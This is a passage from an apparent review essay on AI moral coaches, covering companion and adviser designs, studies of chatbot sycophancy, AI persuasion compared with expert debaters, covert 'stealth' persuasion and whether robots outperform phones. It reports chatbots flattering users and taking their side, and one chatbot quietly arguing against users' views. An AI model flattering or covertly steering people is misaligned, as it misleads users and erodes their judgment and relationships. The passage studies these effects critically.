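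Wilks compares his companion to an orthosis, such as a brace, which supports part of the body, rather than a prosthesis, which replaces a missing part. The companion would talk with its owner for many years and learn her habits, tastes, choices and history. She could then ask it why she had acted as she did, perhaps as a form of therapy. If the daughter rang the doctor in secret and her mother found out, the companion might remind the daughter that she had also gone behind her brother's back when she expected an argument, and had regretted it. The adviser and the Socratic assistant would not necessarily know this.

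The companion is the closest of these designs to Cappuccio's robot as a mirror, and it could be very useful to someone who keeps making the same mistake. But an explanation can fit the facts and still be false. Wilks says the difficulty is finding the best explanation, and he compares the companion to the courts, which explain wrongdoing in terms of motives and desires. A court hears from both sides, however, while the companion would get its information mostly from its owner, including confessions she might not want a future court to read. It could also easily please her with a flattering explanation, since there is nearly always one for what somebody has done.

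### Chatbots that take the user's side

In 2023, Krügel and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and that its advice influenced people anyway. More recent evidence points to a different fault, known as sycophancy, in which chatbots agree too readily with whoever is asking.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on 11,587 requests and statements, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The sample included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

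Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people tested how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not to. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imaginary conflicts. In all three experiments, people rated the flattering advice as better, trusted its source more and were keener to use it again.

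The team's 2025 preprint reports that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may help explain the effect. If the daughter asks about a row over the tablets, a chatbot that talks only about her exhaustion may leave her feeling better and less inclined to ring her mother.

The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The experiments also had no comparison group that went without a conversation, so it is unclear whether the flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair things or the one that disagreed made them more willing. The second possibility would be encouraging for moral learning, because it would mean that a few minutes with a chatbot that disagrees can get people to reconsider.

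Another doubt, which Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) raise in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, is that the human baseline came mostly from Reddit, where people expect an argument. They compared a chatbot with human advisers who had the same task. Participants in the main groups entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

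The chatbot affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, so how people behave on Reddit can't explain the whole difference. Participants also found the chatbot much more trustworthy and rational. Yet the advice made no significant difference to how much people planned to donate, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. A modest effect is still possible, since the figures are compatible with the chatbot reducing donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1.

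Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how it would divide the money, and it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. So a model can answer a test question consistently and still adjust its advice to each person. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a student with rent to pay shouldn't necessarily give away £97. But the chatbot never openly challenged what the person planned to do, which a Socratic assistant is supposed to do routinely. Human advisers did so in only 3% of their conversations.

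These results also complicate the adviser design, because advice meant to follow the user's values could easily follow her wishes instead. If the daughter says that honesty matters most to her and then asks for help with a lie, a good adviser should tell her that the plan conflicts with what she said. But people trust agreeable chatbots more, and a company that wants users to come back has a reason to sell agreeable ones.

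### Changing someone's mind and teaching them something

Chatbots set up to persuade can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare. The AI still moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

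In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a chat with professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence and a chat with the AI raised them by about 21 pence. Maier and colleagues' chatbot had no detectable effect on giving, but it had only been told that someone would ask it for advice. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI had instructions to get people to donate by telling them what their money would achieve. The experiments also differed in their charities and sums of money, but the instructions probably explain much of the difference in results.

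The follow-up to the fundraising experiment suggests that the second chatbot did not teach people to be generous. When the team offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. People who had become more generous would presumably have given more the second time as well. The effects on opinions lasted a little better. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

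The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted how far people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people's sense that they had learned a lot. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a moral tutor has taught them something.

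Persuasion also seems to depend on open argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

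The covert chatbot may have failed because the subject rarely came up, which gave it few chances to influence people. Another chatbot did covertly shift people's moral ratings. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a moral coach to be open about what it is doing. A designer who tried to make the daughter more patient by slipping hints into conversations about shopping would be treating her badly and might achieve very little.

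The experiments by Velez and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues concern persuasion, and neither measured character. People might change their opinion because they understood a good argument, gave up in the face of 37 claims, or left the thinking to the machine. The same ambiguity affects research on moral judgements. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gave people arguments against their own verdicts on two famous dilemmas. In one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The researchers expected more people to change their minds about the first dilemma because they thought emotion would play a smaller part in it, but the proportions did not differ significantly. Even a significant difference would not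 have shown whether the people who reversed their verdicts had seen something new or merely deferred.

None of these experiments tested a Socratic tutor. A fair test would randomly assign people to an adviser, a Socratic assistant or a human teacher for some weeks, and then take the help away. A month later, the participants would face a dilemma they hadn't seen before. Researchers could ask them for the best argument against their own answer, and give them a persuasive but flawed argument to see whether they noticed the flaw. People who had a good tutor should be harder to sway with bad arguments, including the tutor's own. Until a study finds this, the hope that software could teach moral reasoning better than people do is reasonable but has little evidence to support it.

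### What a robot adds to a phone

If a phone can question, advise and remind people, a moral coach may not need a body. Sandoval, who rates social robots above phone apps, told UNSW that robots have a physical body and don't rely on a screen. But his own experience with apps can't show that a robot would have done better. The comparison has also changed since 2020, because a language model can ask a user why he stopped meditating, which the meditation app on Sandoval's phone presumably couldn't do.

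A body helps when the skill being learned is physical. A child can practise a gentle touch on Kaspar but not on a tablet. A body also helps when timing matters. The medicine robot is in the kitchen at noon, can detect whether the compartment is still full, and doesn't have to wait for the woman to open an app, though a pill box with a sensor and a speaker could do much of this for less money. The phone is better for the daughter, who is on a train wondering whether to ring the doctor, because she has it with her.

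It is much less clear that a body makes the advice itself more effective. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave some people replies in a warm, human-like style and others the same kind of advice in a neutral, machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. In another experiment, believing that the advice came from a human rather than an AI made no significant difference either. Whether the reply took their side did matter. This evidence is only indirect, because a friendly tone in a written message is very different from a face that turns towards you when you speak.

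Speech might even make a robot less persuasive than a chatbot. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a robot would need about two minutes to say one of the 294-word replies that the AI gave Hackenburg and colleagues' participants. Few people would listen to a robot for that long without interrupting. If the AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made, a talking robot would lose some of that advantage. A coach may not need it, since users can think better about each question when they take one at a time.

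To test Sandoval's claim, researchers would have to put the same language model, with the same instructions, in a robot, a phone and a speaker. The trial would need to run for months, because a robot is a novelty at first. The robot might work better simply because people find it harder to ignore. That would help the woman who wants to remember her tablets, but it would annoy anyone who, like Nina, never asked for a coach. The robot would also have to work enough better to justify buying one for people who already own a phone.
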